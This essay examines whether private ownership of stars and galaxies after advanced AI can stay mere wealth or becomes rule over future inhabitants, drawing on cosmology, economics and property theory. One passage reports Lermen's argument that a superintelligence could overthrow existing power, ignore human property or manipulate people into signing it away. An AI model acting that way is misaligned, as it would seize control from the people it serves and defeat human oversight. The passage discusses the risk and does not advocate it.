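# Can a private share of the universe's resources be kept separate from control over the future?

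## What there is to divide and why anyone expects to own it

Space resources are the matter and energy of other planets, stars and galaxies. Almost all of them are far beyond anyone's present use, but a number of writers on artificial intelligence expect that to change, and some expect it soon. They predict that advanced AI will make it possible to settle other star systems, that some form of private property will extend there, and that particular people, families or groups will end up with shares as large as whole stars or galaxies. This forecast often comes with the reassurance that such a share would be only wealth, which its holder could enjoy while everyone still took part in government. A *consumption share* is an allotment of this sort, meant for its holder's own enjoyment and not intended to give authority over other people. The question is whether a share can remain a consumption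 share when it consists of star systems run by the owner's agents and inhabited by minds that hold the owner's values.

### What lies within reach

A *self-replicating probe* is a spacecraft that mines an asteroid or a moon at its destination to build copies of itself, which then fly on and repeat the process. One launch could produce millions of probes at no further cost to whoever paid for it. Nobody has built one. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), a paper on how to look for alien machines of this kind, says they could spread through the Galaxy "rapidly and completely". Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* goes further, arguing that a civilisation that already spanned the stars would find it relatively simple to launch a project to colonise every galaxy within range. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) calls the whole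 exercise "extremely speculative" but accepts that much, and turns to what the probes should do once they arrive, which is the more interesting topic for a question about ownership.

The *reachable universe* is the set of galaxies that probes sent from Earth could still reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating, so light sent today will never arrive beyond a certain distance. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts that edge at 16.5 billion light years and counts about 20 billion galaxies inside it, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. (Estimates for the Milky Way range from about 100 billion stars to perhaps 400 billion.) Because volume grows with the cube of distance, probes travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as probes travelling at close to light speed. These limits assume the standard model of cosmology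 and would change if the expansion stopped accelerating.

About three galaxies move out of reach every year, but that is only one part in five billion, and Ord estimates that waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the total. Any need to divide the stars quickly would therefore come from competition with rivals rather than from physics.

The speed of light also limits communication, and therefore control. An order from Earth takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and tens of thousands of years to cross the Galaxy. S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates the limits on communication between galaxies from the distance that light can still cover, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of that distance, and each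 message between the new colony and home uses up another R. If probes travel at almost the speed of light, a colony can send a signal home only if it lies within half the maximum distance. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so colonies in the other seven-eighths of the settled region can never report back.

For nearer galaxies, the problem is delay. The Milky Way and NGC 300, a galaxy about six million light years away, could exchange at most about 2,770 messages, counting those sent in both directions, before the expansion of the universe permanently cut off contact.

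An owner on Earth therefore cannot supervise a distant estate in any ordinary sense. Whoever runs it must travel with the probe or come into being on arrival, and must act on instructions the owner gave long before. The likely candidates are *digital minds*, which run on computers, whether as AIs or copies of people, and may have interests of their own. Olson thinks sending human bodies between galaxies would take enormous resources, whereas the information needed to rebuild a mind should be easy to carry. Researchers often estimate the content of a human brain at hundreds of terabytes, which could be stored in about a milligram of DNA at densities already achieved.

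*Lock-in* is an arrangement that later people cannot realistically undo. Distance makes it easy to bring about, because a correction may arrive millions of years late or never. *Defence dominance* is a condition in which holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it. An early settler can then keep a system without help from any court or police force. Otherwise, ownership lasts as long as stronger neighbours or some common enforcer allow. Nobody yet knows whether defence dominance would hold in space.

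### What today's wealth would buy

Suppose people divided the Milky Way's stars today in proportion to the wealth they already own. The web essay *If the stars were given out today* calculates each person's share using $450 trillion for the world's wealth, an estimate for 2022 from the Swiss bank UBS, and 100 billion for the number of stars. A person would get one star for about every $4,500 they own.

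Wealth has since grown by 4.2% in 2023, 4.6% in 2024 and 10.8% in 2025, according to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026). Compounding these increases on the older figure gives roughly $540 trillion, or about $5,400 per star in the Milky Way. Dividing the same total among the 20 billion galaxies of the reachable universe gives about $27,000 per galaxy. (An estimate from early 2026, based on a round $500 trillion, was $25,000.) At these prices, a person with $100,000 could have either 18 Milky Way stars or between three and four galaxies.

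The two prices are for different markets. The first applies if only the Milky Way is for sale. The second applies if everything is for sale at once, in which case a dollar buys more than three million stars.

Equal division among eight billion people would give each person about a dozen stars if only the Milky Way were shared out, or about two and a half galaxies if the whole reachable universe were. *If the stars were given out today* calculates what people would get if the shares depended on wealth instead. In the Milky Way, people with less than $10,000 would average 0.16 of a star each, and people with more than $1 million would average 400. Elon Musk would get about 100 million, based on his net worth at the end of 2024. If the whole reachable universe were divided this way, even the poorest group would average some three billion stars each, and it is hard to imagine anyone being left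 unsatisfied, according to the essay.

None of this predicts a price. Buyers may care far more about near galaxies than about ones they could never hear from again, and a person who wants an ordinary human life may value both at almost nothing compared with a house on Earth. The price also depends on who governs. The $25,000 estimate came with a lower bound of $250, on the reasoning that if galaxies sold for much less, whoever held power a thousand years later would declare the auction unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

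### Why today's owners might keep their place

The idea that savings could grow into ownership of galaxies owes much of its popularity to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The essay begins with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital has needed workers. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands to swing it. As owners accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which counteracted the growth in inequality.

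Full automation removes the correction. Once machines can do all the work, including making more machines, extra capital stays useful without anybody to operate it, and the share of income that goes to its owners climbs towards 100%. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income (0 if all incomes are equal, 1 if one person receives everything) would settle at, say, 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. In practice, people would save at different rates and earn different returns. For example, the fastest-growing firms tend to be private, and small investors cannot buy into them.

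Trammell and Patel conclude that, without a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, and among these to the ones who save most. When he shared the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up "controlling all the galaxies". This conclusion holds only if the world is stable enough that wars and spendthrift heirs no longer break up fortunes, which would mean a good deal of lock-in. Space also makes the tax harder to collect because, as Trammell and Patel point out, new technology may let capital work in places outside any country's jurisdiction.

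Around the start of 2025, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, responded to an earlier version of the argument by Rudolf Laine. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he gave reasons to doubt that inequality would freeze. For instance, governments might tax the new fortunes, and the Galaxy has 400 billion stars for some 3,000 billionaires. He also imagined each plutocrat as the "immortal god-king" of a colony world, competing for subjects by offering better conditions, and counted this among the outcomes that seemed mostly benign. It may be, but the plutocrats in this scenario would rule people as well as own resources.

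A year later Alexander argued against a fear then fashionable in Silicon Valley, that anyone who failed to get rich before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) would belong to a permanent underclass. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he described rule by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between extinction and abundance. Even under oligarchs, he wrote, the worst case for his readers was owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy that belonged to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth.

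After the joke annoyed people, Alexander put the point more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million, and people with no savings can stay as well off as they are today if 1% of wealth reaches them through charity or the state. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% is enough. He called coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people serious concerns, but about democracy and freedom rather than poverty.

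This is the most appealing version of the idea that wealth can be kept separate from rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, holds a similar view. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, he asks, "What exactly are you going to do with the Andromeda galaxy?" He would be happy for other people to have their galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now, nobody he loved aged or died, and the political order was stable. His view depends mostly on that last condition. He also gives the good argument against it, that "sufficient wealth soon becomes power".

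### Whether anyone's title would survive

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily once one grants several assumptions they leave unstated, including that humans keep most of the capital and that everyone respects private property at unlimited scale. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, comparing the second assumption to scrawling a claim of ownership in crayon and waving it at the sea.

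Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest case for this view in January 2026. He argued that property always rests on somebody's power to enforce it, whether the owner's or a state's, and that superintelligence would overthrow whoever holds power now. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. An AI that obeyed the letter of the law could still persuade people to sign everything away, and a society of many AIs might respect one another's property but not humans', just as humans do not respect the territory that dogs mark out. Lermen did not expect a benevolent AI to protect shareholders either, because he saw no reason for it to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

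Alexander replied that the survival of property was one of many possible scenarios worth thinking about. He agreed that if AI turns out hostile to human aims, nobody gets anything. But he doubted that a successful AI would follow its own idea of the good, because companies have no reason to build one that does. He expected something more like a good remote worker, which serves its users, obeys national law and otherwise follows the specification its company wrote. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite that specification in his own favour would have to get past his own safety staff, the shareholders and the government. Existing institutions would then carry over into the new era, and money might keep its value, partly because influential people have a stake in the present order and partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Lermen objected that companies write these specifications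 for chatbots, and that an AI trained to follow one in familiar situations may neither understand it nor care about it in strange ones.

Lermen seems right that someone has to enforce a deed, and Alexander seems right that this does not settle who will. If people manage to direct superintelligence, they and the institutions around them will decide what titles to galaxies are worth. Private property in space would then survive as a political choice. Everything below assumes that someone chooses to preserve some human property rights, since otherwise there would be no shares to ask about.

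The people who build advanced AI are candidates for a large share because they own stock in the companies that stand to gain most and will be close to the AI systems that settle space. Offering them wealth but no special power to govern looks attractive because it gives those who might otherwise be tempted to seize control a reason to let everyone share in government. With 20 billion galaxies to hand out, giving them some seems a trivial loss to everyone else.

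## Four kinds of control a share can carry, and the argument that they come together

Whether a few galaxies are a small gift depends on what comes with them. A share is called a consumption share because of its intended purpose, but that purpose determines very little about what a holder with several galaxies and a fleet of obedient machines can do.

Writers on the subject tend to describe the worry as one about control. Patel predicted that the heirs of AI investors would end up controlling all the galaxies. Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thought it might feel "weird and bad" to have a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the cosmos for ever. "Controlling" can mean at least four things here.

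### What might come with a share

*Control over use* means deciding what a given stock of matter and energy is for. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Paul Christiano defines values as controlling resources when those resources are used to serve them, whether the values are utilitarianism or "Barack Obama's self-interest". This definition also covers owners who are far away or dead. Wealth brings this kind of control almost by definition, since owning a thing mostly means deciding what it is for.

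*Jurisdiction* means making and enforcing rules for those who live in a place. Wealth gives its owner jurisdiction only where there is somebody to govern and nobody else already governs them. The economist Alexander Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, points to apartment complexes, shopping malls and homeowners' associations, whose owners govern within their boundaries much as a state does. He says the difference is that every resident has agreed to a contract and can leave. A mind that an owner created on a distant planet has not agreed to a contract and may be unable to leave.

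*Political influence* is a say in the rules that apply to all shares. Whether wealth buys it depends on lobbying, bribes and election law. A constitution could in principle give the holder of a thousand galaxies one vote or none.

*Power over other shares* is the ability to buy up, outgrow, threaten or seize what others hold. It depends on growth rates, markets and weapons, and an owner who rules trillions of minds within their own share might have none of it.

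People easily conflate these kinds of control. A reader who replied to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on how to divide space, wrote that "Property is power" and gave the example of rich people paying for laws that take more from the poor. In that example, political influence produces power over other people's holdings. The point is fair for countries where rich and poor live under one legislature, but it doesn't bear on whether someone living alone in their own galaxy has power over anyone else.

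### Dominium and imperium

The idea that ownership is a form of rule is old. *Property and Sovereignty*, by the philosopher Morris Cohen (1927), starts from the Roman distinction between *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, and *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Feudal law hardly separated the two. A baron who held land also held court there, nominated the priest and decided whom his ward would marry. As late as the eighteenth century, the Prince of Hesse could sell his subjects to the King of England as soldiers.

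Cohen thought that modern property had kept more of this than lawyers admitted, and that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings." A property right, he argued, is a relation between an owner and other people rather than between an owner and a thing, and its essence is the right to keep those people out. If they need the thing to live, they need the owner's consent, and the owner can ask for work or obedience in return. In Cohen's biblical example, Jacob has to serve Laban because Laban alone decides who gets his daughters and cattle. Owners can also collect rent and interest, which amounts to a power to tax what other people will produce. Cohen held that this power, together with command over the labour of those who cannot afford to refuse, is the essence of what sovereignty has historically been.

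He did not think this was an argument against private property, since people always need some form of government. He thought it meant that people should judge property law as they would any other government.

Cohen's mechanism gives owners power over people who need what they own. A well-fed person on Earth does not need a galaxy a billion light years away, so its owner gains no power over that person by shutting them out. Owners who all have more stars than they can use would also have almost no power of this kind over one another. Within a single estate, though, the owner's power is close to total. A digital mind needs energy and a computer for every moment that it runs, and in a privately held star system both may belong to the owner. If they do, the mind depends on the owner more completely than a steelworker depends on an employer.

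The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2017), in *Property and Sovereignty*, objects that Cohen confuses affecting people with wronging them. An owner and a sovereign can both say "this is up to me", but a sovereign must rule on behalf of the people, whereas an owner may use property for any purpose, subject only to limits set from outside. Ripstein is right about this difference, and it makes a title to an inhabited galaxy look worse. A public authority sets those limits, for example by taxing owners or forbidding them to discriminate. If no such authority reached the galaxy, its owner would have a sovereign's power over the inhabitants without the duty to rule on their behalf.

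Thomas Merrill makes a different correction in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*. He accepts that property and sovereignty are both forms of government but denies that more of one always means less of the other. People who favour strong property rights want plenty of help from the state against strangers. Owners of galaxies would want that help too, unless defence dominance let them manage without it.

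### From cash income to a kill switch

Cohen gives no scale for how much command an owner has. Philip Trammell, co-author of the essay on capital in the 22nd century, has since proposed one with Anson Ho, his colleague at the research institute Epoch AI. Their paper, *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), ranks ways of sharing an automated economy's income by how much control of the machines each gives citizens.

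Philanthropy gives people the least control, because they receive only what the owners of robots choose to give. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens influence firms only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more control, since the state owns shares, votes with them and collects dividends even if the firm moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares and can cast the votes themselves. Citizens have the most control when each also owns particular machines, fitted with a device to redirect, stop or even destroy them.

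Trammell and Ho know that the kill switch sounds cartoonish, but they include it because people who receive small dividends can't strike as workers can. Being able to switch off machines might give them the leverage that workers once had from withholding labour. Trammell and Ho are also less sure than many people that cash is a weak guarantee, because every rich country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

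As they acknowledge, control has more than one dimension. A wealth fund that votes aggressively might give citizens more say over firms than millions of scattered private holdings would. Their scale also leaves out jurisdiction, because an index fund has no residents to govern. A star system run by the owner's agents would give the owner considerably more control than the kill switch does, because the owner chooses the machines, what they build and who will live there.

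The scale suggests that shares could be made harmless by giving people the income and keeping the stars themselves in public hands. This could work well near Earth, but it fails far away because the income has to reach its owner. On Olson's figures, colonies in seven-eighths of the region that probes could settle can never get even a signal back to Earth, let alone a dividend. The only benefit an owner who stays on Earth can get from a galaxy in that region is control over how it is used, in the hope that it serves ends they care about.

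### Five cases

The four kinds of control come apart in some cases and travel together in others.

| Case | Control over use | Jurisdiction | Political influence | Power over other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An energy allowance spent near Earth | Yes | No | No | No, unless the holder saves and invests it |
| A star left untouched for its beauty | Yes | No, nobody lives there | No | No |
| A star spent on prolonging the owner's own life | Yes | Only over helpers, if they are minds with interests | No | Little, since the fuel goes on living |
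| A star system settled by a billion new minds who share the owner's creed | Yes | Yes, through the owner's agents | Only if the newcomers vote | Possibly, if they build probes or weapons |
| A holder who also votes on common rules | Depends on the share | Depends on the share | Yes | Only through the rules |

The energy allowance is probably what most people picture as a consumption share. Its holder lives among neighbours and under a government. The owner of the untouched star rules no one, but exercises the right that Cohen thought essential, which is to keep everybody else out.

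Some objections to unequal shares are not about control. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* points out that a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much negentropy (roughly, the capacity to do useful work) as one. If owners use negentropy to extend their lives, the owner of one galaxy must die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. That would be a serious grievance even if the longer-lived owner never gave anyone an order.

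An owner who creates a billion new minds gains jurisdiction over them. The owner's rule may be mild because they agree with it, but the owner chose their creed. They might also give the owner political influence. Another reader of the essay worried that people would clone themselves to win later rounds of a distribution, and the reply was that a person's clones could count as a single claimant. It is much less clear how to count a billion separate believers whose creator designed them to believe.

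People can have a vote on common rules without owning any stars. If everyone gets one vote, wealth can bring influence only indirectly, but if votes are allocated by holdings, as they are among shareholders, owning more gives a person more votes.

### The argument

The case against the harmless share is about the settled star system, and it goes like this:

1. Personal wants use a negligible part of an astronomical share.
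2. The rest, if used, serves ends the owner chooses, through agents the owner chooses.
3. Such uses create inhabitants, and distance leaves the owner's agents as the only effective authority over them.
4. Private shares make up nearly all of what the future will contain.

So to divide the resources is to divide control over the future.

Premise 1 relies on *saturating wants*, which a limited amount of resources can almost fully meet, and implies that nearly all of a large share is surplus. Premise 2 gives the owner control over use of that surplus, and premise 3 adds jurisdiction. Some of the support for premise 3 comes from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which notes that the neighbours of an occupied galaxy might need millions of years to learn that an aggressor had conquered it and to prepare a response. Only enforcement already in that galaxy could work. Premise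 4 extends a claim about each estate to the future as a whole.

The argument doesn't require owners to be greedy or cruel. Somebody who only wants to fill a galaxy with happy people would end up ruling them. It doesn't assume that owners have political influence either, so the conclusion would still follow if a constitution barred every owner of a star from voting. Leaving government with everyone is therefore not enough, because everyone might still vote on the common rules while nearly all the people who will ever live are subject to some owner's private rules.

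The premises can also fail separately, with different results. If owners value a longer life *linearly*, so that twice the resources are always twice as good, they may use all their stars' resources for themselves and have no subjects. If an enforcer of common rules travels with every probe, owners can still decide what to build but no longer have final authority over whoever lives there.

### Control in proportion, and what domination would take

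According to the argument, each owner's control is proportional to their share. At the price worked out earlier, about $27,000 per galaxy, someone with $500 billion could buy some 18.5 million galaxies, a little under 0.1% of the total. These would contain nearly a billion billion stars on Ord's lower count. That is far more than anyone has ever ruled, but more than 99.9% of the future would lie outside it, and the people there might never hear of the owner.

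To get from here to domination of everyone, the argument needs another premise:

5. Shares grow, or give their holders power over others.

Christiano observes that if all resources were invested, the world would grow but the distribution of resources would stay the same. Premise 5 therefore requires some holders either to grow their resources faster than others do, perhaps by saving while others spend, or to take what others have.

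*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* would block one way control could pass to a few people by making shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, use them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. It cites the privatisation that followed the Soviet collapse as a warning. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade.

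Cohen's history of English land gives some reason to hesitate about making galaxies unsellable. He thought that land that was hard to sell had kept the aristocratic families in power, and that great families hold on to leadership less securely when their wealth is in money. Unsellable galaxies would stop anyone from buying up the rest, but they would also leave every dynasty in place for good. That tradeoff seems good if the shares start out equal, but it looks a lot like the old land law if they start out in proportion to the wealth of the 2020s.

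### How much of the future would be private

Premises 1 to 3 are about what happens inside a private share. People could still decide how much of the future lies inside such shares, and premise 4 fails if they hold most resources in common, reserve them for shared purposes or leave them unallocated.

Nobody owns a star today, and the law may not allow it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate celestial bodies by use, occupation or claiming sovereignty. Salter argues that a purely private settlement avoids the ban because it does not extend any country's sovereignty. But according to Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, almost everyone accepts that the ban covers individuals too, although some think it permits mining companies to own what they extract. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* supports the stricter reading by pointing out that private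 title normally depends on a state to guarantee it. The later Moon Agreement goes further and calls the Moon the "heritage of all mankind", which could allow countries with no space programme to make claims for redistribution.

The current American position leaves the question open. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed outer space "the province of all humans" and open to settlement by American citizens. Scott Pace, executive secretary of the National Space Council in Trump's first term, said the phrase was consistent with the treaty but did not make space a commons in the legal sense (Smith 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*).

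If Salter's reading prevailed, the treaty would support premise 3, because it would bar governments from claiming territory but allow private ownership. Governments would still have to authorise and supervise their citizens' activities, but Salter says that supervision is not jurisdiction.

Leaving resources unallocated has more support among people who think about the far future. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists delaying decisions on space governance among the ways to keep civilisation's options open. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, is a scenario in which an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI carries over into permanent rights over cosmic resources, and some people buy up others' galaxies. But *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* reports that the accompanying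 plan for space also floats releasing resources in stages, with 10% at once, another 10% after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and so on. The essay's own version would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process.

The shells would make premise 4 false for a very long time. A sphere 1,000 light years in radius has about two parts in 10²² of the volume of the reachable universe, and about 16.5 million shells would remain. The outermost fifth of the distance contains about half the volume, so about half the reachable universe would be left after four-fifths of the shells. Under the 10% plan, if each date were ten times as far off as the one before, the last tenth would fall due in ten billion years. At the present rate of loss, most galaxies would be out of reach by then unless somebody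 had already settled them.

So somebody would have to go and hold the reserve, or at least keep other people's probes away from it. Those custodians would be as far from Earth as a private owner's agents and as hard to correct. Leaving resources unallocated postpones private ownership but also creates a trustee, and whoever writes the trustee's instructions has the control an owner would have had. Political influence, which could be left out of the argument while nearly everything was private, would then matter more than wealth. And if each tranche eventually goes to private holders, premise 4 becomes true, though the owners might be chosen more fairly.

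A permanent reserve avoids this last problem. Forethought mentions setting resources aside for impartial moral purposes as a public good that people might fund through compulsory taxes. Suppose a fraction *c* of everything is permanently held in common, and a holder owns a fraction *s* of the remainder. The holder then controls *s*(1 − *c*) of the future. With nine-tenths in common, the share controlled by the owner with $500 billion drops from just under 0.1% to just under 0.01%. With half in common, private owners still decide what happens to the other half. The conclusion weakens steadily as *c* rises, with no threshold at which it fails.

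Making the shares equal would not separate them from control either. If every living person got two and a half galaxies, premise 4 would be true and control would be divided equally, but it would not be shared. Each person would have full control over their own galaxies and none over the rest, so a majority appalled by what happened in one person's galaxies would have no vote on it.

Defenders of consumption shares would do better to keep the private part small. A million galaxies for the builders of AI would be lavish by any human standard, but only one part in 20,000 of the total. Premise 4 would then be false, but the first three premises would apply as before to anyone living in those galaxies.

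## How much of a galaxy one owner can consume

The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. *Disk Mass from Large-scale Dynamics* estimates that the Milky Way is as bright as 23 billion Suns, give or take 20%, so its output is roughly 10³⁷ watts. (It has far more than 23 billion stars, but most of them are dim.) Someone who used a gigawatt around the clock, the output of a large power station, would use about 400,000 times as much energy as the average person does now, enough to keep several jumbo jets permanently in the air. That would be one part in 10²⁸ of the Galaxy's output, roughly the same proportion as one atom in a human body.

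Nobody needs another star to live like this. If all eight billion people used a gigawatt each, they would use one fifty-millionth of the Sun's output. They couldn't do it on Earth, because the total is about 45 times the sunlight that reaches the planet and the waste heat would kill everyone, but there is plenty of room elsewhere in the solar system.

So premise 1, that personal wants use a negligible part of an astronomical share, is true by an enormous margin for anyone who wants roughly what very rich people want today. It is much less obvious for people who would want other things once they could have them.

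### Wants that level off and wants that don't

Economists usually model a saturating want with a logarithm, u = ln x, where x is the amount of resources and u is how much the owner values having them. Each doubling of resources then adds the same amount of value. In an example from *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds exactly as much value as going from $100 million to $200 million. A linear want is modeled as u = kx, so the millionth galaxy adds as much value as the first.

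A logarithm is a slightly awkward model of saturation because it never stops rising, so the table also includes a curve that levels off. In the table, x is in gigawatts and k is 1, and numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Want | One gigawatt | The Sun's output | The Galaxy's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off: u = x/(x + 1) | 0.5 | Almost exactly 1 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Logarithmic: u = ln x | 0 | 40.5 | 64.5 |
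| Linear: u = x | 1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁸ |

An owner whose wants level off could go from owning the Galaxy to owning only the Sun without noticing. An owner with logarithmic wants would notice, because the drop from 64.5 to 40.5 is equivalent to halving their power supply about 35 times. Getting from a gigawatt to what the average person uses today takes just over half as many halvings. Most people would probably say that a second $10,000 a year would do more for them than a second $1 billion, which suggests that ordinary wants, such as comfort, level off faster than a logarithm.

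Most people also want several things at once, and if they value one of them linearly, it takes nearly all of a large owner's resources. Suppose an owner with total resources R devotes x to comfort and y to something they value linearly, and judges the result by u = a ln x + by. The last unit devoted to comfort adds a/x to u, and the last unit devoted to the other thing adds b. The owner does best when these are equal, at x = a/b. This amount doesn't depend on R, so once the owner has devoted a/b to comfort, all further resources go to the linear want.

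Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) works through a similar case, with a square root in place of the logarithm. A person with $100 trillion spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations of themselves. The exact figures are arbitrary, but the result hardly depends on them. If comfort stops being the better use of power at one gigawatt, it takes 10⁻²⁸ of a galaxy's output. If the linear want were a trillion times weaker, comfort would still take only 10⁻¹⁶. A whim that never affected how somebody spent money on Earth could therefore determine how they use almost all of their galaxy.

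Some evidence suggests that people don't work like this. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% real return. We would expect them to give much more if wants for oneself saturated quickly and moral wants did not. People may simply devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of want, however rich they get, as they would if their utility were logarithmic in the resources spent on each. But billionaires don't personally consume the other 94%. Much of it goes back into companies they control, which looks more like an example of premise 2 than a counterexample to premise 1.

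It is also possible that nobody has linear wants and that most of the universe stays empty. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that diminishing returns may leave advanced civilisations with no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, which would help explain why astronomers see no sign of them. But this outcome requires nearly everyone to have diminishing returns, and tradable shares make it less likely. Forethought expects owners with saturating wants to swap most of what they hold for safe resources near Earth. They would be trading with people who want more galaxies, so a few such people could end up owning most galaxies.

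### A longer life

The most sympathetic linear want is the wish to go on living. Forethought points out that someone can coherently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. The July 2026 reply to *AI 2040* relied on this when it argued that 1,000 galaxies would support about 1,000 times as many years of life as one. If so, premise 1 is false for an owner who values extra years this way, because they could consume everything they owned.

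The physics mostly supports the reply. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy, even in a universe that expands for ever. Living beings have to get rid of heat, so they have a minimum temperature and therefore a minimum rate of energy use. Hibernating for longer and longer stretches can't sustain them for ever, because it requires an alarm clock, and every alarm clock uses power and eventually fails. Conscious life must therefore end eventually, though more fuel postpones the end.

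For a while, it seemed that an owner might make up for having fewer resources by waiting to use them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, observed that erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and that the universe is cooling. By waiting more than a trillion years, a civilisation could get up to 10³⁰ times as much computation from the same energy. On that view, an owner of one galaxy who waited could easily outlive an owner of a thousand galaxies who did not.

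Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in this. A computer doesn't have to dump its waste heat into the cosmic background radiation, because the universe is full of other things that can still absorb disorder. One unit of negentropy erases one bit of error no matter when someone uses it. Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. How much thinking an owner can do therefore depends on how much they hold, as the lifespan argument requires.

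Still, there are two limits on what a thousand galaxies can do for one person. The first is that a person needs a body or a computer, and these may not last. A star like the Sun releases about 10⁴⁴ joules over its life. If somebody could store it all, it would power a one-gigawatt life for some 4 × 10²⁷ years, and the stars of a whole galaxy would power it for more than 10³⁸. Protons may decay before then, and ordinary matter with them, though Sandberg and colleagues put this no earlier than 10³⁴ years from now. If it happened anywhere near then, the owner of a single galaxy would lose their body or computer before using up their fuel. They could instead spend those 10³⁴ years using about 30 trillion watts, more than humanity uses today. More galaxies would make this life grander or faster but would not add calendar years. If protons are stable, the original argument stands.

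The second limit is that the fuel has to be where the owner is. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, imagines a civilisation that surrounds distant stars with collectors and uses the stars' own light to push them towards itself before the expansion of space carries them out of reach. Hooper does not specify how the civilisation would do this. A star like the Sun would reach about 1% of light speed after being pushed for a billion years. By gathering stars from up to about 160 million light years away, the civilisation could multiply the starlight available to our small group of galaxies by several thousand.

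Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, objects that smaller stars are too weak to cover such distances in time. He thinks the civilisation could more easily move to the nearest rich cluster of galaxies and travel from star to star there, which could keep it warm for up to ten trillion years.

Either way, one very long life could use roughly a thousand galaxies, but not the 18.5 million that a $500 billion fortune might buy at the price calculated earlier, because by Hooper's figures most of those galaxies could never be brought together.

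An owner who uses a star to support one life rules nobody, except perhaps a few helpers, but still decides what the star is used for. With a whole galaxy, that decision has a lot of influence over the future. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the light of a galaxy like ours could power some 5 × 10³⁵ minds of similar efficiency. An owner who keeps it all for a single life has decided that none of the others will exist.

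### Copies and rivals

Distant galaxies are more useful for making copies of oneself than for prolonging one's own life. Someone might think 2,000 blissful copies twice as good as 1,000, and the copies don't need to be near the original. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish between goals that depend on contact across a civilisation, which gain little from very remote expansion, and goals that each place can fulfil by itself. Making copies is the second kind of goal, while a long life is the first, because its fuel has to be brought to the person living it. Most ways of consuming resources in colonies that can never report home involve putting someone there to consume them.

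Calling an owner's copies of themselves "consumption" is misleading, because the copies are inhabitants. Each has its own experiences once it is made, however closely it resembles the owner at first. An owner who makes copies therefore gains jurisdiction over people as well as control over how resources are used, just as an owner who settles a star system with believers does. The owner might sincerely call this private enjoyment, but a galaxy full of people would be living under arrangements that one person chose for them.

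Status rivalry is linear in a different way. In an example from Forethought, someone wants more galactic-scale art installations than their rival has. A simple formula for this person's utility is u = x/z, where x is what they hold and z is what the rival holds. No amount of x is enough, because the rival can always add to z. Bennett and colleagues note that moving matter uses up negentropy through friction, much as computing does through errors, so art on that scale would consume resources even if it had no practical use.

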